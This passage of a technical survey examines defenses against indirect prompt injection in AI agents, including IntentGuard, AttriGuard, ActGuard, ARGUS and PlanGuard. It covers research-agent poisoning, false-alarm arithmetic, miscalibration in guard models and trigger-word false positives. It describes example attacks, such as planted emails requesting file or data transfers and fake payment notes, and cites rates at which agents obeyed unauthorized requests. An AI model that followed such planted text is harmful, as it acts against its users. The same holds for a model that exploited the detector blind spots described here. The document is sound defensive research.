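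One explanation is that the small detector uses structure well, while the large model relies mainly on the text's meaning. Another is that inserting an injection into a rewritten page left traces in the HTML, which the detector learned to recognize. Comparing the twins can't rule this out, because only one page in each pair has had anything inserted. A test on untouched pages would help settle the question.

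Of these 38,675 injections, 37,095 were in the explicit style and only 398 were in the stealth style. These counts don't establish that stealthy injections are rare on the web, because a real page entered the collection only if the agent's own classifier or one of 25 keyword patterns selected it and at least four of six votes by language models then confirmed an injection. The test therefore excluded attacks that those filters couldn't recognize.

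## Using context: the user's task, the source and the requested action

The sentence "Please send the signed lease to the address below" can be harmless or hostile, depending on what the user asked for, who wrote the sentence and what the agent can do. Its wording and structure aren't enough to tell which it is.

| User's request | Where the agent reads the sentence | What the agent can do | Reasonable verdict |
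|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to my landlord and send whatever she needs | An email from the landlord's usual address | Send files | Legitimate, so carry it out |
| Summarize this morning's email | The same email | Send files | Legitimate, but report it instead of acting on it |
| Reply to my landlord and send whatever she needs | A stranger's comment on a property website | Send files | Suspicious, because the commenter has no say over the lease |
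| Summarize the comments on this page | The same comment | Only read pages | Suspicious, but the agent can't send anything |

A filter that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in all four cases, so any threshold will misclassify some of them.

### What a detector can use besides the text

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested their paired emails with users who wanted a reply, for example to confirm receipt of finalized contracts. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in over 97% of these cases, compared with about half when the user asked only for a summary. The user's task affected how often the model replied, but much less than it should have.

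They describe the rest of the context using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. They ask who makes the request (in the lease example, the landlord), who would receive the result (whoever owns the address), whose information or interests are involved (the tenants'), what kind of information or action the request concerns (a signed contract), and under what authority the agent would act (the user's permission).

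Knowing who wrote a text helps only if the detector also knows what that person may decide. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines prompt injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. For example, an airline's website can tell an agent that a flight is full, but a comment from another traveler shouldn't be enough to rule the flight out. The paper's benchmark has 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the task the agent is already doing. Without a defense, attacks on the agent's decision rules, its available actions or its picture of the current situation succeeded more often than attacks on its goal. The more successful kinds can read like ordinary data, so a detector that looks for a new goal may miss them.

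Earlier messages in the session can show what the user meant to allow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents in 300 scenarios where a user authorized the agent to handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. Without a history of ordinary requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the unauthorized requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. With a history, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. These results are for agents, but a detector could use the same history.

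Instructions are normal only in some types of source. Setup steps belong in a README, but an instruction for the reader's assistant to open a file is odd in a restaurant review. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) prompts a language model to judge an agent's actions and look for text that isn't ordinary content for its type of source. The model also receives the user's original request, the tool that supplied each value in the proposed action, and an excerpt from that tool's output.

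The requested action also matters. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A detector can therefore be stricter about a request to send a file than about a request to open another page.

A detector also has to judge each request separately, because a single message can contain both an authorized request and an unauthorized one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for a permitted internal task and for a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

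### IntentGuard: tracing instructions to their source

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an instruction in an email is harmless unless the model intends to follow it. A detector that looks only for instructions would flag a professor's email about how to submit homework, even though an agent summarizing the email has no reason to follow them. The paper's system, IntentGuard, tries to identify which instructions the model is about to follow and where each one came from.

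IntentGuard works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It supplies the opening words of the reasoning, which lead the model to list the instructions it intends to follow. When the model is about to finish reasoning, IntentGuard inserts a line that makes the model revise the list. The prompt also includes an example list.

IntentGuard then compares each listed instruction with overlapping windows of text across the whole prompt, each half as long as the instruction. By default, it scores each window by how many words it shares with the instruction, ignoring their order, and counts a score of at least 0.7 out of 1 as a match.

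If an instruction matches only the user's or operator's text, the agent continues. If it matches a tool output, IntentGuard can alert the user and wait for confirmation, or it can blank out the matching text and run the model again. For example, a misled agent asked to summarize the morning's email might list "send the signed lease to the address below" as an instruction. IntentGuard would find those words in the landlord's email and alert the user.

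Kang and colleagues mainly tested the version that blanks out text. They compared it with PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the rest. PromptArmor used the same model as the agent, either Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20B. They ran the tests on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites. These are the results for attacks written from fixed templates.

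| Benchmark and model | Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | None | 77.3% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 60.7% | 25.9% |
| | IntentGuard | 77.3% | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | None | 64.9% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| | PromptArmor | 64.9% | 53.8% | 27.8% |
| | IntentGuard | 64.9% | 67.3% | 5.1% |
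| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | None | 84.0% | 61.2% | 46.2% |
| | PromptArmor | 84.0% | 70.4% | 25.1% |
| | IntentGuard | 81.0% | 75.6% | 5.2% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | None | 74.0% | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.0% | 61.3% | 26.6% |
| | IntentGuard | 74.5% | 69.2% | 6.1% |

Neither defense raised a false alarm in any of these settings. But AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, so the actual false alarm rate there could still be up to about 3%. On Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer tasks with IntentGuard than without it, possibly because the extra steps interfered with its reasoning.

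The comparison probably understates what PromptArmor can do. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested it on AgentDojo, using the setup PromptArmor's developers recommend. On average, 0.5% of fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.1% against Llama 3.3 70B, down from 16.9% and 15.5% without a defense. The agents and attacks differed between the two tests, but PromptArmor's judge model may well explain much of the gap in results.

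IntentGuard's list also doesn't fully capture which instructions the model will follow. In a check under a stronger attack, Qwen3-32B followed 30.2% of instructions. More than a third of those, or 10.9% of all instructions, were missing from its list. These figures combine the user's instructions with injected ones, so they don't give the share of attacks that IntentGuard would miss.

A more basic limitation is that IntentGuard treats every instruction from untrusted text as malicious. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want an agent to follow such instructions, such as a to-do list in an email, and say the user should mark that email as trusted. Until the user did so, IntentGuard would raise an alert about the landlord's request, even though the user had told the agent to send the landlord whatever she needed.

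### Judging the action instead of the text

Several systems from 2026 wait until the agent proposes an action and then check what led to it. AttriGuard (He et al., 2026) runs the agent a second time with the same history, but with the tool outputs rewritten so that they keep their facts and no longer read as commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." If the agent still proposes an equivalent action, AttriGuard allows it. If not, AttriGuard treats the action as driven by the untrusted text and blocks it.

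On AgentDojo, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B when AttriGuard was used. When there was no attack, Gemini completed 67% of tasks with AttriGuard and 58% with no defense, while Llama completed 54% with AttriGuard and 60% with no defense. He et al. excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes, and tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine an action.

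The main objection is that legitimate actions often depend on untrusted text too. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't supply her account number. The agent has to get the number from a banking tool, so the tool's output influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient.

They built 24 cases of this kind and measured how strongly untrusted text supported each action, using a score reconstructed from another defense, *CausalArmor* (2026). Moving a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool output shifted the score toward indicating an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing Alice with an unauthorized recipient did.

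AttriGuard had similar trouble with these cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ahad and colleagues supplied the actions themselves, so these percentages don't predict how AttriGuard would perform in use. When agents chose their own actions and conflicting text was present, AttriGuard cut unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%.

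*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on tasks where some third-party instructions are legitimate. At each step, the agent also predicts which tools it may need next. If it then chooses a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard hides passages from earlier tool outputs one at a time to see which made that choice more likely. It also looks for the source of values such as addresses and web links, because an attacker can leave the tool unchanged and alter only the recipient.

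A language model then uses the user's request and the proposed action to judge whether the suspicious passages are malicious. ActGuard hides any passage labeled malicious, and the agent chooses its action again. The test used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attacks, and an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defense | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
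|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% | 54 |
| ProtectAI (content filter) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 101 |
| PIGuard (content filter) | 3.2% | 1.4% | 118 |
| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% | 106 |

The two content filters blocked nearly all the attacks but also nearly all the legitimate work, because they examined only the text and many of these tasks required the agent to follow instructions in it. Tracing the values was especially important to ActGuard's result, since removing that step raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5% on one part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test AttriGuard, so there is no direct comparison between it and ActGuard.

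### OpenAI's comparison with detecting lies

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that filters which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary ones usually miss fully developed attacks. The argument, illustrated by the email with the invented permission, goes roughly as follows:

1. Mature attacks read like ordinary correspondence.
2. What makes them hostile is a false claim.
3. A filter sees the text but not the facts that would expose the claim.
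4. Detecting such an attack is therefore as hard as detecting a lie.

There is good evidence that some attacks read like ordinary correspondence. For example, Meta's guard models scored near chance on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails. It is less clear how common such attacks are, because OpenAI was describing the most effective ones it had seen, and the scans of the public web searched only for stock phrases. Even if they are common, filters can still be useful against cruder attacks.

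A falsehood is what makes some of these attacks hostile, but not all of them. Permission to send employee data has to come from the user or the company, not from the email. A system that knows what they have permitted can therefore stop the transfer without finding out whether the meeting in the email took place. In other cases, such as the travel refund that a department head has supposedly approved, whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the claim is true.

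A filter that receives only an email can't check this, but its designers can give it more information. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against what the agent has already read. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill asking for a second payment to another account. ARGUS labels each passage according to whether earlier evidence supports it. A phrase like "per compliance policy" counts as unsupported unless the agent has retrieved such a policy.

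Before a payment, ARGUS checks whether the supported passages alone justify the payment details and whether the payment stays within the user's request. In a test with 320 attacks, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% with no defense, and ARGUS blocked at least one action in 7.5% of tasks. The benchmark has only 40 different tasks, so 7.5% is about three tasks.

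Some claims will remain impossible to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compare two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the claim is true and one in which an attacker invented it. An agent that acts with probability *p* wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* when the claim is true and wrongly acts with probability *p* when it is false. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so any policy that reduces one increases the other by the same amount.

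The proof doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. That depends on what the system can verify, for example by checking a sender's cryptographic signature or looking up an approval in company records. OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds when the right action depends on a claim the system can't check. In those cases the system can ask the user, but asking often reduces the time it saves them.

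### What it costs to supply context

Giving a detector more context means showing it more private information. ActGuard's judge, by default OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, receives the user's request, the proposed action and the history of tool outputs. In a real office, that history could include private emails and bank records. A company could run the judge on its own computers, but it would need a good enough model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the agent completed only 24% of its tasks under attack, and 69% of the passages that ActGuard flagged were hostile, compared with 87.5% with GPT-5-mini.

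These systems also slow agents down. AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. CausalArmor saves time by running its checks only before privileged actions, so an agent that is just reading would not wait. But this only works if the list of privileged actions is complete.

The judge also has to read untrusted text, which can mislead it just as it can the agent. *PlanGuard* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a separate planner that never receives untrusted text. The planner determines which tools the user's request needs, and a second stage checks the intent behind the agent's actions to reduce false alarms. The false positive rates were 0.97% on a test with high-stakes actions, such as transferring money, and 3.28% on one with tools that mostly look up information.

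A plan made without reading anything is less useful when the task depends on what the agent finds. For example, an agent told to do what Alice asks in her email can't plan the work until something has read the email. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, complete plans made at the start were accurate only 10 to 16% of the time, even without an attack.

### When there is no instruction

All of these systems look for an instruction or check an action, but manipulation of a research agent may involve neither. The agent reads many pages and writes a report, and a false recommendation on one page can end up in that report. IntentGuard may find no instruction to trace, and AttriGuard doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's writing.

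In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this problem with three open-source research agents. They added recommendations for made-up businesses and products only to the agents' copies of public pages. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 46 of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

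They then tried to detect the changes in the finished reports. For each question, they compared the altered report with the one the same agent had written from unaltered pages. As a baseline, they compared unaltered reports on the same topic with one another. The maximum score for similarity in meaning is 1.

| Research agent | Altered report and its clean version | Two clean reports on the same topic |
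|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The altered reports were more similar to their clean versions than clean reports on the same topic were to each other, so an unusually low similarity score would not reveal the change. That baseline is somewhat low because the clean reports answered different questions within a topic, and two clean reports on the same question would probably be more alike. Still, a false recommendation may take up only one sentence of a long report, which would barely change the score for the whole report. In ordinary use, there would also be no clean version for comparison.

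Checking the pages for unnatural writing didn't work either. Three measures of how predictable a text is to a language model had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted passages were more fluent than the ordinary posts around them, so a filter for awkward text would have removed genuine posts more often than planted passages.

A language model could judge every retrieved page, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 33 to 61% to the number of model calls. Checking only pages that users can edit would add 7 to 11%. They calculated these increases without testing how well such a judge would work.

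In a test, blocking eight sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, lowered Co-STORM's average quality rating only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the rating was not very sensitive to the choice of sources, and blocking the sites also removes firsthand advice that may not exist elsewhere.

More context could also help. A system could check whether an independent source confirms that a recommended business exists, and could treat medical advice from a single anonymous post with more caution than a restaurant tip. But confirming that a business exists doesn't show it is any good, and even an honest recommendation for a little-known business may appear on only one page.

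## False alarms, rare attacks and confident misses

Most tests of detectors contain a far higher share of attacks than an agent is likely to meet. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of tool calls. In test sets that also included normal records, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share. As attacks become rarer, a detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) falls even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same, so each alarm is less worth investigating.

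### When attacks are rare

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of N texts, πN are hostile and the detector flags R of those. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags F of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a company's agents read a million pages, 100 of them hostile, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the hostile pages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%.

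Perfect recall, catching all 100 hostile pages, would raise precision only to 1.0%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless page in 11,000, for half the alarms to be genuine. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate was the factor that limited its performance.

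The base rate in this example is a guess. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about one web page in 124,000, but the rate could be much higher in a targeted inbox. If 1% of the texts were hostile, the same detector's precision would be 48%.

The formula also assumes that only the proportions change, while the harmless texts stay as they were in the test. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much a change in the harmless texts matters. Despite an AUC of 0.879, one of their detectors had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Rarity also lowers the precision of LLM judges. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) had GPT-4.1 look for several categories of manipulation in other models' output, and its precision fell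 in every category as the manipulation became rarer.

### When documents are long

False alarms also add up when a detector splits a long document into passages and flags the whole document if any passage scores above the threshold. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless document of 30 passages with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. In the earlier example, splitting every page into 30 passages would produce about 260,000 false alarms instead of 9,999. To keep the rate for whole documents at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one passage in 3,000.

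A detector's errors on real documents are not independent, since it may flag every page of a report about prompt injection and no page of a lease. In Liu's results, ProtectAI v2, a guard model from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors would have affected about 71% of tasks. The same calculation gives 71% for PIGuard, but the actual figure was 59.8% because its errors were more concentrated in certain tasks. Assuming independence therefore overstates the problem somewhat, but a system that stops at every flag would still have been useless with either detector.

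A published false positive rate may refer to passages or to whole documents, and the two are easy to confuse. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes tests of the authors' own company's detector with a target of at most 1% false positives. The detector gives a long text the score of its highest-scoring passage, but every text in the test was short enough to fit in one passage. The 1% target therefore shows little about the false positive rate on a 30-page contract. A company can instead set the threshold using complete documents of the length its agents read, but if this raises the threshold, the detector will miss more attacks.

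### Three guard models with fixed thresholds

A threshold chosen on one kind of text may also fail on another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each model's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset, a collection of short prompts, then kept it for five kinds of test.

One test used the deepset prompts themselves. Two used emails and tables from BIPIA with an instruction added at the end. In one, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the other, it told the model to reply in a different format, such as emoji or code. The fourth test used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. The fifth was NotInject, which contains no attacks.

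| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Documents with scams or misinformation | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Documents with hijacks | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The models missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. They did well on jailbreaks, which are close to what they were built to catch, and badly on hijacks in documents. Even on deepset, where the threshold suited the harmless prompts exactly, all three models missed more than half the attacks.

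The false positive rate changed just as much.

| Share of harmless texts flagged | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Emails and tables (BIPIA) | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts in the jailbreak set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

If ProtectAI v2 had been set to a 1% false positive rate on short prompts, it would have flagged 40% of ordinary emails and tables.

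The models still missed 96 to 100% of the hijacks when Biswas reset their thresholds on the documents to flag 1% of the harmless ones. The scores of hostile and harmless documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on this test, which is worse than guessing.

An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 80.5% of the hijacks because its threshold, also set from the short prompts, was too high. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and its AUC of 0.91 means it ranked most hijacks above most harmless documents. A lower threshold should help the judge, while the three guard models probably need different training.

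These results rest on only 210 planted attacks in documents from one source, and the choice of source matters a great deal. In Liu's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 10.4% of attacks on BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate, but 69.4% on AgentDojo, where the attacks are explicit commands to take an action. A request to answer in emoji is also less alarming than a request to send money. Still, when Biswas gave the documents to two small Qwen models, about 40% of the attacks worked. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors weren't missing only weak attacks.

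### How confident the misses were

The title of the paper refers to the scores of the missed attacks. A detector that gives a hostile text 0.45 with a threshold of 0.5 has nearly caught it, and a cautious system could send such texts to a human. A score of 0.001 gives no such warning. Biswas measures this with severity, the average distance between the scores of the missed attacks and 1:

S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the missed attacks

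Here M is the set of missed attacks, |M| is their number, and pᵢ is the score of attack i. If a detector misses two attacks and scores them 0.01 and 0.03, severity is (0.99 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.98. Severity doesn't depend on the number of harmless texts.

In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.990 and 0.999. The models gave almost all missed attacks a score that most people would read as "certainly harmless". If people had reviewed only the middling scores, they would not have seen these attacks.

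Part of this result follows from the definition. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold t, so severity can't be lower than 1 − t. The thresholds here were between 0.004 and 0.028. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, severity had to be above 0.996 whatever the model did, so we learn little from the measured 0.998. Biswas acknowledges this minimum and points out that the missed attacks scored well below the threshold. That is convincing for ProtectAI v2 on short prompts, where they averaged about 0.001 against a threshold of 0.028, but less so for the larger Prompt Guard 2, where they averaged about half the threshold.

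Even with its threshold at 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only 47% of the deepset attacks. A text that scored 0.01 therefore ranked above 99% of the harmless prompts and more than half the attacks, so a score of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance of attack.

### Why calibration error can hide the problem

There is a standard test of whether scores can be read as probabilities. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts it scores around 0.2 turn out to be hostile. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort texts into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of hostile texts, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more texts:

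calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of hostile texts in bin b|

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

A detector can have zero calibration error even if it can't tell hostile texts from harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are hostile and the detector gives every text a score of 0.01. All the texts fall in one bin, where the average score and the hostile share are both 0.01, so the calibration error is zero.

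On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 similarly had a calibration error of 0.062 over all the texts but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so even scoring every one of them zero would have added at most about 0.07 to the overall error. Biswas proves in general that if a detector gives m attacks out of N texts a score near zero, they add at most m/N to the calibration error. As attacks become rarer, that contribution shrinks toward zero, even though the detector misses the same share of them.

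Every text used to calculate the 0.907 error is an attack, so the error is 1 minus the average score, which was about 0.09. That average includes the attacks the model caught, which were 47 of the 60 at its very low threshold. The error therefore shows how badly the scores would mislead someone who took them as probabilities, not how many attacks got through. With an average score of 0.09, the model could have caught at most 19% of these attacks at the common threshold of 0.5.

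### Harmful wording or injection structure

Biswas also tested what the guard models were responding to. He wrote some instructions with harmful wording and others that hijacked the answer in harmless words, then presented each one either alone or inside an ordinary document. A detector that recognized injection would score instructions higher inside documents, where they don't belong, while one that recognized only harmful content would respond to the wording regardless of placement.

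| Average score | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, harmless wording | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI v2, harmful wording | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), harmless wording | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), harmful wording | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), harmless wording | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), harmful wording | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Placing an instruction in a document lowered its average score in five of the six comparisons and raised it from 0.001 to 0.005 in the other. None of the models seems to have learned that an instruction is more suspicious in someone else's document. In a further test with ProtectAI v2, meaningless padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so length didn't cause the drop.

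Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content instead of structure. The table supports this for the larger Prompt Guard 2, which scored harmful wording far higher than harmless wording, but not for ProtectAI v2, which scored instructions presented alone higher when their wording was harmless. ProtectAI v2 may have learned to recognize bare commands, which would explain why it did much worse when the command was inside an ordinary email.

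### Trigger words

False alarms often have a simpler cause. The classifier has learned to treat a single word, such as "ignore", as evidence of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing such trigger words, to measure this. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 prompts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. One question in this style asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

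Guard models from 2024 raised many false alarms on the harmless prompts in NotInject. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. Li and Liu then trained their own model and tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the tokens it flagged were its trigger words. They generated 1,000 harmless examples containing these words and retrained the model from scratch with the examples included. Its false alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and its accuracy on attacks rose from 76% to 77%.

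Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, published newer results, broken down by the number of trigger words.

| Harmless prompts flagged | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
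| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's rise from 1.77% to 10.62% is an increase from 2 prompts to 12. The trend is plausible because six of the eight models flagged more prompts with three trigger words than with one, but most of the differences between models are only a few prompts.

Newer guard models haven't necessarily solved the problem. These eight models look for harmful content, such as requests for help with violence, so a word like "ignore" is unlikely to trigger them. A model can also do well on NotInject by flagging very little. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 let through 99.7% of the NotInject prompts but caught only 28% of attacks. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard is more interesting because it also had the best average F1 score on their tests of harmful content. It compares how well the labels "safe"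 and "unsafe" explain the whole text, rather than predicting a label directly, so a single word should be less likely to decide the result. Lek and colleagues didn't test whether it catches prompt injection.

Training on harmless texts with trigger words also has limits. *PIDS-Bench* added such texts to the training data of two neural classifiers. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same way, but not on real security-related prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test set still flagged about a third of those real prompts. Even at the most favorable threshold, the benchmark's three trained classifiers flagged 23 to 28% of them.

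Li and Liu's own model shows the same limit. Liu found that it gives exactly the same scores as PIGuard, the detector that flagged a password confirmation as an attack with full confidence, even though the confirmation contains no obvious trigger word. Some of PIGuard's false alarms come from formatting. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. NotInject can't reveal this kind of error because its prompts are short sentences (half have 21 tokens or fewer) that look nothing like tool outputs.

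### What a fair comparison needs

Two detectors' recall can be compared only at the same false positive rate. Fomin gave one language model four prompts for judging whether a text was an attack. With one prompt it caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while with another it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. Much of the difference in recall comes from the model flagging texts more readily with the second prompt, so the recall figures alone exaggerate how much better that prompt is. Goehausen and Sousa handle this by adjusting their detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false positive rate. They admit that this slightly favors their own product, since they choose the threshold on the test texts. Fixing the threshold beforehand on separate texts is safer.

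The test should also use texts from sources that weren't used to build any of the detectors. In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets were either entirely hostile or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their texts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A simple classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time from features of a language model's activations. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other texts from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%, so no single correction would work for all published figures.

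Abbasi and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this with records of tool calls. Detectors trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52, but one of these designs reached 0.996 when they trained it on AgentDojo itself.

The harmless texts used to test a detector have to resemble what the agent will read. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails in Liu's sample, but it flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Liu knew these outputs were harmless because he collected them by running each benchmark's own correct sequence of tool calls with no attack present. A company could do the same with its own tools. The results may hold for a while even as those tools change, because detectors with few false alarms on one of these agent benchmarks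 tended to have few on the other. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.28 for recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless texts. Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%.

Overlap with training data is harder to rule out, because few developers publish what they trained on. PIGuard's developers do, and Liu found 1,116 texts from BIPIA in their data. This explains why PIGuard did so well on that benchmark and so badly on AgentDojo. Removing exact copies isn't enough. PIGuard caught nearly all the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test even though none of them were in its training data, because they came from the same authors and appeared in the same kinds of document as the attacks it was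 trained on.

Training on the words of an attack in a different setting, however, didn't help. PIGuard had been trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the ones containing attacks it hadn't been trained on. A check for overlap between training and test texts should therefore compare their origin and format as well as their sentences.

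Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on texts formatted like tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between the test attacks and the parts of its training data he checked. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. At its default threshold, it flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but that result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.9%. At that upper limit, it would raise roughly 9,000 false alarms in a million harmless pages. To show that a detector meets the rate of 0.009% in the earlier example, a test would need about 33,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

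## A direct comparison on legal contracts

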